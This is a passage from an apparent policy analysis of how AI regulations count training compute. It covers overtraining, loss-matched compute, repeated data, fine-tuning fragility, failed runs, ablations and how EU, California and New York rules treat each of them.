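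They then compared real models trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP each and given equal inference budgets. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and succeeded 49.9% of the time, while the best compute-optimal model had 455 million and succeeded 27.3% of the time. On multi-step arithmetic, another 37-million-parameter model scored 57.9%, against 18.4% for a compute-optimal model with 901 million parameters. The same inference budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the large one only one. Overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower.

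These results have large caveats. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. On one set of school science questions, the untuned models of both kinds scored below 0.2%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but in real use someone has to recognise the right attempt. This is easy when tests can check a program, but hard for something like medical advice.

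### Loss-matched compute

A model's loss-matched compute is the number of operations needed to train a compute-optimal model to the same loss. Dividing the model's counted compute by this number gives the factor by which overtraining has raised the count.

Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 × 10^9 parameters and was trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, so its training compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants takes four steps.

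1. Work out the two penalties. The size penalty is 482.01/(8 × 10^9)^0.3478 ≈ 0.173, and the data penalty is 2085.43/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658 ≈ 0.032. Together they come to 0.205, for a loss of about 2.02.
2. Divide the same total of 0.205 as a compute-optimal model would. The condition for the best split gives the size penalty a share of β/(α + β), or 51.3%, and the data penalty the other 48.7%. That makes 0.105 and 0.100.
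3. Find the model that has those penalties. N = (482.01/0.105)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 parameters, and D = (2085.43/0.100)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 6.4 × 10^11 tokens.
4. Multiply: C ≈ 6 × (3.4 × 10^10) × (6.4 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Llama 3 8B therefore used about 5.5 times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model would have needed for the same predicted loss, but it is about a quarter of the size. It uses about 5.2 × 10^10 fewer operations per token than the 34-billion-parameter alternative, so the operations saved match the extra 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A service handling 30 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about a year.

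The table repeats the calculation for other models and constants. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B assumes 15.6 trillion training tokens, the number implied by its total training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The loss-matched column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and the last three columns give the ratio of counted to loss-matched compute under three fits.

| Model | Counted FLOP | Loss-matched FLOP | Ratio, Besiroglu and colleagues | Ratio, Hoffmann and colleagues | Ratio, Sardana and colleagues |
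|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Model A (3.8B) | 7.5 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Model C (0.6B) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 81 | 32 | 76 |

Overtraining accounts for almost all of Model C's count but barely affects the largest model's. The ratio rises slowly at first, and an experiment in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) helps explain why. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor E fell in a straight line as compute grew. Models trained on more tokens per parameter followed a higher line with nearly the same slope.

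If the slopes are the same, the ratio depends on how far a developer overtrains and not on how big the model is. Suppose a model has m times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Rearranging Gadre and colleagues' formula gives

counted / loss-matched = [(m^η + m^(−η)) / 2]^(1/η)

where η is half the common value of α and β. With the average of Besiroglu and colleagues' two exponents, η is about 0.178. Going to twice the optimal ratio then costs only 4% more compute, and going to ten times costs about 60% more. At a hundred times the ratio is 5.5, and at a thousand times it is 32. A modest amount of overtraining is therefore cheap, which is another reason it is so common.

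Sardana and colleagues also found parallel lines, for up to 500 tokens per parameter, and concluded that models learn with similar efficiency at each ratio. But each line describes what happens when a developer increases model size and data together, so it doesn't mean that another trillion tokens help a model of fixed size as much as the last trillion did.

### How far to trust the ratios

All of these ratios involve some extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest dataset had 500 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times as many, and Model C on 72 times as many. Llama 3.1 405B is about 25 times the size of their largest model. *Skaling* (2026) measured the formula's error outside the range of the data used to fit it. On one collection of training runs, the average error was about two and a half times the in-range error when predicting the effect of more data, and more than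 three times the in-range error when both model size and data were far outside the range.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much further data would help. The last column of the table uses the constants they got from all 47 runs. The exponents are rounded to two decimal places, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed can matter, and the constants come from a different dataset and model design. They roughly double the ratio for the two Llama models but leave Model C's about the same. No single curve fitted the smallest model's long runs well.

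Llama 3 8B's loss-matched compute is therefore between about 8 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on the constants chosen. The formula does not determine whether a loss-matched count would leave the model above the EU's lower threshold. Model C's loss-matched compute is between 1.6 × 10^21 and 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, at least 24 times below the threshold whichever constants are chosen.

### The annex's reversed pair

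Models A and C are on opposite sides of the 10^23 line, but the formula ranks them the other way round. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants:

L(A) ≈ 1.817 + 0.224 + 0.055 ≈ 2.10

L(C) ≈ 1.817 + 0.427 + 0.023 ≈ 2.27

Model C's size penalty alone is larger than Model A's two penalties combined. Model C's loss could not fall below 2.24 even with unlimited data, so further training could never bring it down to Model A's. Model A also has the lower predicted loss under the other two sets of constants, and under all three sets its loss-matched compute is more than eight times Model C's.

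Most of Model C's training came well after the amount of data had stopped limiting its performance. Training on the last 18 trillion tokens took 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, almost as much as all of Model A's training, and lowered Model C's loss by less than 0.007, according to the formula.

The formula predicts only loss, and the two models' real abilities could differ from what that suggests. It also assumes similar data and methods, and the annex doesn't say what text either developer used. A developer with better data could make a small model stronger than its loss-matched compute suggests. But the predicted gap of 0.17 is larger than the entire reduction in loss that the formula predicts from Llama 3 8B's overtraining.

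The European Commission counts every training token in full, however small the update, and its list of exclusions doesn't mention overtraining. California and New York make no exception for it either.

The EU's lower threshold is a special case because most of the models that the Commission based it on, including Model C, were heavily overtrained. At 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model would need only about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A compute-optimal model at the threshold would have about 29 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 2.03, well below Model C's. The Commission meant the threshold to cover the billion-parameter models that developers actually release, so Model C is above it as intended. It is more surprising that Model A falls below the threshold, since it is more than six times as large as Model C.

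Under the guidelines, a model's actual abilities override its training compute, which offers a way to correct both results. But the Commission describes such cases as exceptional, and a provider whose model is below the threshold would have to conclude that the model is covered anyway.

Overtraining is much less likely to put a small model above the higher thresholds. Llama 3 8B, for example, would have needed about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

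### Many passes over the same data

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again, but a model learns less from a passage it has already seen. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same data, to measure how quickly the value of repeated data falls (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023).

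A few repeats do almost no harm. They trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. With many more passes, the benefit faded towards zero. They replace the number of tokens in the loss formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

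U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates at about 15. D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data. With three repeats, the four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh data. No number of repeats can raise D′ above U · (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique data.

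The annex's Model G, which has 2.6 billion parameters, is an extreme case. Its 164 passes over 61 billion tokens mean that U = 6.1 × 10^10 and R = 163:

D′ ≈ (6.1 × 10^10) × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−163/15))) ≈ 9.8 × 10^11

The model processed about 10 trillion tokens, but because it repeated its data, they were worth just under 1 trillion fresh tokens. One pass over that much fresh text would have taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP instead of the 1.5 × 10^23 that the European Commission counts. The count would have passed the 10^23 threshold at around the 105th pass, and by then the formula puts the model at 99.9% of the most it could ever get from its data.

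Model G also has fewer parameters than would be optimal for a trillion tokens. Putting D′ into the loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants gives a loss of about 2.16 and a loss-matched compute of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the count. This estimate is rough because it mixes constants from two sets of experiments.

The real number could be lower still. Muennighoff and colleagues found that some models, including ones trained for 44 passes, got worse partway through training. Their formula greatly underestimated the final loss of these models because it cannot represent harm from repetition. But the same experiments also showed that repetition can be worthwhile when data is scarce. With only 100 million unique tokens, the best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as in compute-optimal single-pass training. This cut the loss by more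 than half but took around 7,000 times as much compute.

The value of repeating training data may also depend on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. The R* estimate of 15 is for ordinary models only, so a regulator could not safely apply it to every design.

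### When more training does harm

In the examples so far, extra training on fresh data has always helped, if only slightly, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it made the finished model worse. The researchers took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, that its developers had saved at different points in training, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions.

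Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more tokens were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of human preferences, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so half of its pre-training compute did not improve the fine-tuned model.

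Springer and colleagues attribute this to what they call progressive sensitivity. They trained smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a heavily trained model may lose more of what it learned in pre-training. Past a certain point, this loss outweighs the gain from further pre-training.

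The paper calls the effect catastrophic overtraining, which makes it sound more general than the evidence shows. The paper did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect began at about 2,500 in the smaller model, so the larger one may not have trained for long enough.

Later studies suggest that how a model is trained matters as much as the number of tokens. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this reduction makes later small changes to the weights do more damage. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the amount that fine-tuning erased rose sharply just as the learning rate began to fall.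 They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero for all their small models and still found that longer training made them more fragile.

If the training recipe is part of the cause, a better one should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up. Their models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters finished pre-training with a higher loss than models trained the usual way, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than the best of those models. The advantage also appeared in models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

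In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a training method that favors weights that still work well after small changes. They took a billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method to train it on 50 billion more. Compared with the standard recipe, the model forgot 31% less when they fine-tuned it on mathematics and lost 40% less performance when they compressed its weights to four bits each. In their smaller models, the method's benefit grew with the amount of training.

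The harm therefore seems real but avoidable, because a developer who notices it can release an earlier version. Extreme ratios alone do not establish that Model C or Model G got worse with training.

These studies also show a weakness in loss-matched compute. Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had a pre-training loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative, but was the better model after fine-tuning. By the loss formula, that gap is almost as large as the entire reduction in loss Llama 3 8B got from training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion. A regulator who used pre-training loss to decide how much compute to discount could rank such models in the wrong order.

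### How much overtraining adds

Overtraining is clearly inefficient compared with using the same compute on a larger model, but it can improve a model a lot compared with stopping early. At 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B would have trained on 160 billion tokens with 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Its developers used 94 times that much compute, which lowered the loss as much as a 17-fold increase would have under compute-optimal training. For Model C, using about 3,000 times the compute was equivalent to a 37-fold increase.

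Small models also seem to keep improving for longer than some researchers had expected. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in loss, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for their smallest model. An earlier proposal was that no amount of data would let a model below a certain size match a compute-optimal one. Scores on a broad set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading rose as the loss fell, and the same drop in loss raised scores more when the loss was already low. A small drop in loss can therefore matter more than it appears to. However, their experiments stopped well short of Model C's 60,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss formula implies that there are losses a small model can never reach.

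The bigger objection is that loss-matched compute leaves out the reason developers overtrain. Llama 3 8B and its 34-billion-parameter equivalent have the same predicted loss, but the smaller model can process four times as many tokens for the same compute. That makes it practical to offer the model to more people, or to let them run it on their own machines. Some risks depend on the number of users as well as the model's ability, and the editors of Erben and colleagues' study note that reach is one of the criteria the EU can use to decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

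Repeated attempts could even reverse the ranking of Models A and C. Model C can make about six attempts with the compute that Model A uses for one. If Model A solved a problem 40% of the time, Model C could match it with a success rate of just over 8% per attempt, provided that its attempts were independent and the user could tell which answer was right. But extra attempts don't help with problems that Model C can never solve, and those problems matter most for a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models.

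How much the lower cost of running an overtrained model should matter depends on the threshold. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Making a weaker model cheaper doesn't give it those capabilities, so counting the compute used for overtraining overstates what this threshold is meant to measure. The 10^23 threshold is for models that people can use for a wide range of tasks, and a cheap, widely used model fits that purpose better, even if its abilities are modest.

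Models of similar quality can also have different regulatory counts depending on when the computation takes place. Erben and colleagues list the growing use of compute at the time a model answers as one reason pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. A developer who overtrains a small model uses more compute in training so that the model needs less in use. This may reduce the model's lifetime compute, but it raises the amount that regulation counts. A competitor can offer the same quality with a lower count by training a larger model for a shorter time and using more compute to run it.

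## Failed and restarted runs, ablations and discarded branches

Unlike overtraining, much of the computation in a project does not change the weights of the released model. Developers repeat calculations to save memory, lose work when a chip fails, restart runs that went wrong, abandon whole models, and run hundreds of experiments to decide how to train the next one. Repeated calculations and faults can add from a few percent to a third or more to the compute used in a single run. Over a whole project, experiments and failures can use several times as much compute as the final training runs, so the total depends heavily on whether a law includes them.

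### Recomputing results to save memory

Each layer of the network produces intermediate results, called activations, in the forward pass, and the backward pass uses them again. To save memory, developers can use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them.

The extra cost depends on the share of the forward pass, r, that the developer repeats:

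C ≈ (6 + 2r) · N · D

Repeating the whole forward pass (r = 1) gives 8 · N · D. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens would take 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation and 1.04 × 10^25 with full recomputation. The second figure is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the extra operations only reproduce numbers that the chips had already calculated.

The case for excluding recomputation is therefore strong, and both the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude it. Casper and colleagues object that this creates a loophole. They would count every operation the hardware performs, even those the final model doesn't theoretically need, such as multiplications by zero. But the loophole looks small, because a developer would have to misreport the size of its model or the number of training tokens to pass off useful training as recomputation.

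### Faults and rollbacks

Training runs on thousands of chips stop often because the chips depend on each other's results, so a single failure can halt the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Meta had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Smaller jobs can run longer between failures. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours for a Meta job on 1,024 chips.

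To limit the damage, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other information needed to continue. After a fault, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If faults happen at random times, each one costs half the interval between checkpoints on average:

share of work repeated ≈ I / (2 · M)

I is the interval between checkpoints and M is the average time between faults. If a fault occurs about every three hours, a run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes repeats less than 3% of its work, while one that saves every hour repeats about 16%.

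Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Only part of the rest was repeated work. *MoFa* (2025), which models how long pre-training takes, divides unproductive time into starting the job, recovering from faults and saving checkpoints. The chips do little arithmetic for much of that time. Rollbacks therefore probably added well under a tenth to the operations in those 54 days.

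Less careful developers can lose more progress. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a training run that lost substantial progress by reloading old checkpoints. When the same developers trained a 123-billion-parameter model a month later, they saved checkpoints more often, made jobs store their progress before stopping, and lost less.

Developers may also roll back when the loss suddenly jumps. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start up, lists unexplained jumps among the reasons companies end a job. Meta saw few such jumps while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

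### Starting again from scratch

A setup mistake can waste much more compute than a hardware fault, because the error may be in every checkpoint. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building the open 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes such a case. After a trillion training tokens, the model was doing worse than expected, and the team restarted from the beginning.

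The cause was a bug in how the software split the model across chips. Each chip held part of every layer and should have used its own random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Instead, all the chips used the same seed, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025).

The first attempt took about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The completed run, on 11 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting the failed attempt would add 9%. The increase is this small because the team caught the problem fairly early. Counting the failed attempt would add 50% if a developer restarted halfway through, and would almost double the total if the failure came near the end.

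### Abandoned models and ablations

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na et al., 2025) measured the energy used to build OLMo, AllenAI's series of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Six of the models it lists were unreleased and used only for internal experiments. Training them took about 84 of the 913 megawatt-hours used for complete training runs. One 7-billion-parameter model accounted for 67 of those 84 megawatt-hours. By comparison, OLMo 2 7B, which AllenAI released, took 157.

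In post-training, developers can drop an unpromising approach sooner. According to *BootSeer*, teams try different methods and end a job if it doesn't quickly produce improvements.

Ablations are usually much smaller than the final run, but developers run many of them. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested most of its architectural choices on a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens. Each trial took about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the compute for SmolLM3's full training run. The team changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if it helped, or if it did no harm and brought some other benefit.

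Many of these trials don't lead to a better model. In one, the team stopped the model from attending to unrelated documents in the same training sequence. The loss and almost all the test scores stayed the same. The team adopted the change anyway because it speeds up training on long texts. The trial was useful mostly because it showed that the change was safe.

Hugging Face used 276,480 chip-hours on the main training run for SmolLM3. It used another 115,200 on more than 100 ablations, and 46,080 on a restart and related debugging. Together, these additions equaled 58% of the main run's chip-hours.

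The OLMo team's experiments were of similar relative size. Morrison and colleagues count 813 development runs, which tested things like data mixtures, initial weights and learning rates. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours, half as much as the complete training runs. About 70% of the environmental impact of development came from work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so the team's experiments were not all very small.

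AllenAI's next generation of models needed far more experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used to develop Olmo 3, which has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours, while experiments, failed runs and ablations took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. That total excludes synthetic data generation, which the team did on a different type of chip.

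The paper says this share was about 50% in the team's earlier work. But the earlier study found that development used half as much energy as the complete runs, which made it a third of the combined total. Development's share of energy therefore rose from a third to 81%, and its energy use relative to the final runs grew about eight- or ninefold.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to extra stages of training. Each stage has its own data and settings to test, and Olmo 3 had at least six rounds of development, compared with one for a simple pre-trained model. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training but more than 91% in every post-training stage. The final post-training runs are often short, so a few dozen attempts can easily use more compute than the final run.

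### How much laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to final training runs (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending because they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these companies' final runs from the training compute of their released models, assumptions about how efficiently they used their chips, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

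The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which put the company's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at $5 billion. Epoch AI based this on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research. It doubled the research figure because it assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. About $500 million of the total went to the final training runs of released models.

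The table compares these companies with the open projects.

| Project | Unit | Final runs' share | Other work for each unit of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, up to 13 billion parameters | Energy | 67% | 0.5 |
| SmolLM3, pre-training | Chip-hours | 63% | 0.6 |
| MiniMax | Dollars | 23% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% | 4.6 |
| Z.ai | Dollars | 12% | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 10% | 9.4 |

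The company figures probably overstate the compute that goes into experiments because they measure spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If OpenAI's other work got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs did, the final runs' share of FLOP would be about 18% instead of 10%. "Other work" also includes basic research and synthetic data.

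The estimates for the final runs are uncertain too. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost, and estimates of its cost range from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models would cut MiniMax's final share to about 12%, although Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they couldn't also exclude the experiments behind those models.

Spending on experiments can also grow while final runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A law that counted experiments could therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one that counted only final runs.

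Counting the whole Olmo 3 project, rather than only the final runs, could put it above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The final runs for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 1.22 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The whole project took 8.34 million chip-hours, which would come to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. The real total is probably lower because experiments use chips less efficiently, but it would still exceed the threshold if average utilisation were above 34%.

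### How the rules treat this work

The European Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" and gives two examples: exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. Ablations clearly fit this description because a developer learns from them which data mixture or learning rate to use, and nothing else from the trial reaches the final model.

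SmolLM3's first trillion tokens probably fit as well. Unlike exploratory research, the run was a serious attempt to train the final model, but the team kept only the discovery of a bug. Runs that fail without anyone learning anything are harder to classify, because the Commission's general rule is based on results, while recital 111 of the AI Act is based on intentions.

The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP more clearly excludes discarded attempts, because it counts only the compute used to update the model's parameters, and a discarded attempt updated a different set.

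Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum leave out abandoned models and ordinary ablations. Casper and colleagues would count both, because they see repeated rounds of training, testing and retraining as integral to development, even if the final model doesn't descend from every round.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act leave most of this open, because neither defines the "original training run" that the total must include. SmolLM3's two attempts could be two runs, of which only the second produced the model, or one run that was restarted. A lawyer could also argue that the original run is everything the chips did between its start and end. That would count recomputation, which neither act mentions, and steps repeated after faults. Whether the acts exclude the same compute that the EU explicitly excludes would then depend on how a regulator or court reads one phrase.

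A failed run may have legal consequences in these states even if its compute doesn't count toward a later model. The definition of a frontier developer covers intended compute, so a company whose run fails early may have a frontier developer's duties without having a frontier model.

### Cases that don't fit neatly

Steps lost in a rollback belong to the run that produced the final model but don't affect its weights. They fall into a gap in the Commission's guidelines because they contributed nothing to capabilities, yet the exemption for lessons doesn't cover them, since researchers learn little from a broken chip. In practice, whether they are counted tends to depend on the provider's method. A provider that uses 6 · N · D will naturally enter the number of tokens in the completed run and leave out the repeats, while one that works from chip-hours will include them. The difference seems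 likely to be a few percent for a well-run project, which is well within the Commission's 30% margin of error.

A failed run is easier to deal with when the next run starts from one of its checkpoints. Suppose a run goes wrong after 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer returns to a checkpoint from 4 × 10^24, changes the settings and trains for another 5.5 × 10^24. The final model is the result of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and only the 10^24 between the checkpoint and the failure is lost. The Commission requires providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build on, so the first 4 × 10^24 counts, whatever the developer calls the run. It also counts under Erben and colleagues' test. Including the lost 10^24 as well would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and put the model above the threshold.

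Suppose a developer trains four complete models in parallel, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the best. The Forum and Erben and colleagues would count one run, while Casper and colleagues would count all four, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines could support either count. The other three runs might be excluded because people used them only to learn which run was best, and their weights are gone. But the Commission counts discarded synthetic data because a developer has to generate all the samples to find the best ones, and the same reasoning could apply to the four models.

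The narrower count is a better guide to capability. If the runs' scores vary randomly around the same mean, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above it. Choosing the best therefore helps, but much less than using four times the compute on one model. If the developer instead averages the weights of several versions, as Meta did in post-training Llama 3, the compute behind every version in the average counts under the EU's rules.

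The word "humans" in the Commission's exemption causes a different problem. Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code and run experiments. An agent could, by itself, run hundreds of small trials, read the results, and write the best settings directly into the file that controls the final run. These trials improve the model, but not "only through lessons learnt by humans", so on a literal reading their compute counts. If the final run takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the trials take 4 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, compared with 7 × 10^24 if human researchers had run the same trials.

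It's hard to see why it should matter whether a person or an agent reads the results. The final model is the same either way, and another developer could reuse a lesson from an agent as easily as one from a person. A developer could also try to keep the exemption through a formality, by having an employee read a summary of the results and approve the settings.

Erben and colleagues' test mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what the computation does to the model, not on who learns from it. The test excludes trials on small separate models, whoever runs them. It does include active learning, in which a system chooses training data according to the model's current performance. If an agent watched the final run and kept adjusting the data to target the model's weaknesses, the compute the agent used to choose the data would probably count.

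The agents also run a language model to plan experiments and write code, which uses compute that human researchers doing the same work would not add to the total. This compute may soon be significant. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Morrison and colleagues also expect automated research to increase the number of experiments. The Commission could fix the main problem by removing the words "by humans", but this would make the exemption much larger.

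### Why chip records include it all

The hardware method uses chip-hours, which don't show what the chips were working on. A cluster may run the final training job, a dozen ablations and a failed attempt in the same week, and a regulator who has only the cluster's total hours would count all of them. SmolLM3 used 437,760 chip-hours in total, 1.58 times as many as its main run. Olmo 3's total is 5.6 times that of all its final runs combined.

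An accurate utilisation figure corrects for idle time but not for wasted work. Utilisation falls when chips sit idle while a faulty machine restarts, which lowers the estimate. But repeating an hour of lost training uses the chips as heavily as the first time, so the estimate includes both hours. If a provider measures utilisation while training is running smoothly and applies it to the entire period, the estimate also counts idle time as work. For a run with 90% effective training time, that would overstate the operations by up to 11%.

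The compute total includes recomputation if the provider's utilisation figure covers every operation the chips perform, but not if it covers only the operations in the 6 · N · D formula, as it often does when engineers compare training setups. The two definitions can give totals that differ by a third for the same run, so a provider who borrows a utilisation figure from elsewhere needs to know which definition that figure uses.

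Erben and colleagues treat the breadth of chip records as an advantage. A hardware estimate gives a ceiling for the count, and if the design-based estimate is far below it, a regulator can ask what explains the difference. But they also propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates as the official count, which would count some of the excluded work. Suppose the design-based estimate for a model is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer recomputed every forward pass and repeated 5% of the training steps after faults, so the hardware estimate is 1.4 times as high, or 1.19 × 10^25. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the threshold, even though the extra operations added no capability.

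To prevent this, the developer has to separate the work before calculating the total. It could label each job with its purpose at launch and record which checkpoint the job started from. It could then trace the final model back through its checkpoints and add up only the steps along that path, which would leave out failed branches and repeated steps. Recomputation happens within each step, so the developer would have to subtract it separately.

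### The risk of relabelling

The main argument for counting failed runs and experiments is that developers could otherwise game the total by choosing what to call an experiment. But Casper and colleagues accept that there will always be grey areas, even with a broad count. For example, a company may do basic research that helps many later models, and no accounting rule can determine exactly how much of it belongs to each.

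Developers can't easily exclude training compute by relabelling it. A developer might call the first half of a run "exploratory research" and count only the second half as training. But under the EU's rule on existing weights, the first half still counts if the second half starts from its weights. To keep the first half exempt, the developer would have to discard those weights and lose most of what it had paid for.

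A developer can legitimately leave out the compute it used to find a better training recipe. If it uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on ablations, it may be able to train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that would otherwise have needed 1.2 × 10^25. The count then understates the model's capability compared with others from the same period. Including the ablations wouldn't reliably fix this weakness, because they might have achieved nothing and a competitor could copy the recipe without running any. Denain and Wu similarly argue that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a company that learns what worked from others could get the same results for much less money. Their data don't clearly show this happening. MiniMax devotes a larger share of its spending to final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a company that is catching up, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

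Regulators could also watch for relabelling without adding experiments to the count. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemised reports that an auditor can check, with a justification for each exemption. The documentation the Commission expects from providers doesn't include a list of the runs they left out of the count.

Such a list seems feasible. Morrison and colleagues published chip-hours for each stage of Olmo 3, split into development and final runs, and they cite this as evidence against the claim that detailed reporting is impractical. At a minimum, they want developers to report the ratio of development compute to final-run compute. AllenAI has fewer teams and models to track than a large company, and it has no threshold to avoid. But even this ratio would help a regulator. If it jumped from 5 to 15 between two similar models from the same developer, the regulator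 could ask which work had moved from one category to the other.

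## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement-learning rollouts

Developers increasingly train models on AI-generated data, such as synthetic text, a teacher model's predictions or the model's own rollouts (its scored attempts at tasks). Generating this data shapes the released model's weights, unlike ablations and failed runs. But developers often discard most of what they generate, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate the discarded data. The model that generates the data can also be far larger than the one trained on it, so most of the compute counted for a small model may come from running a large one.

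### Where the operations go

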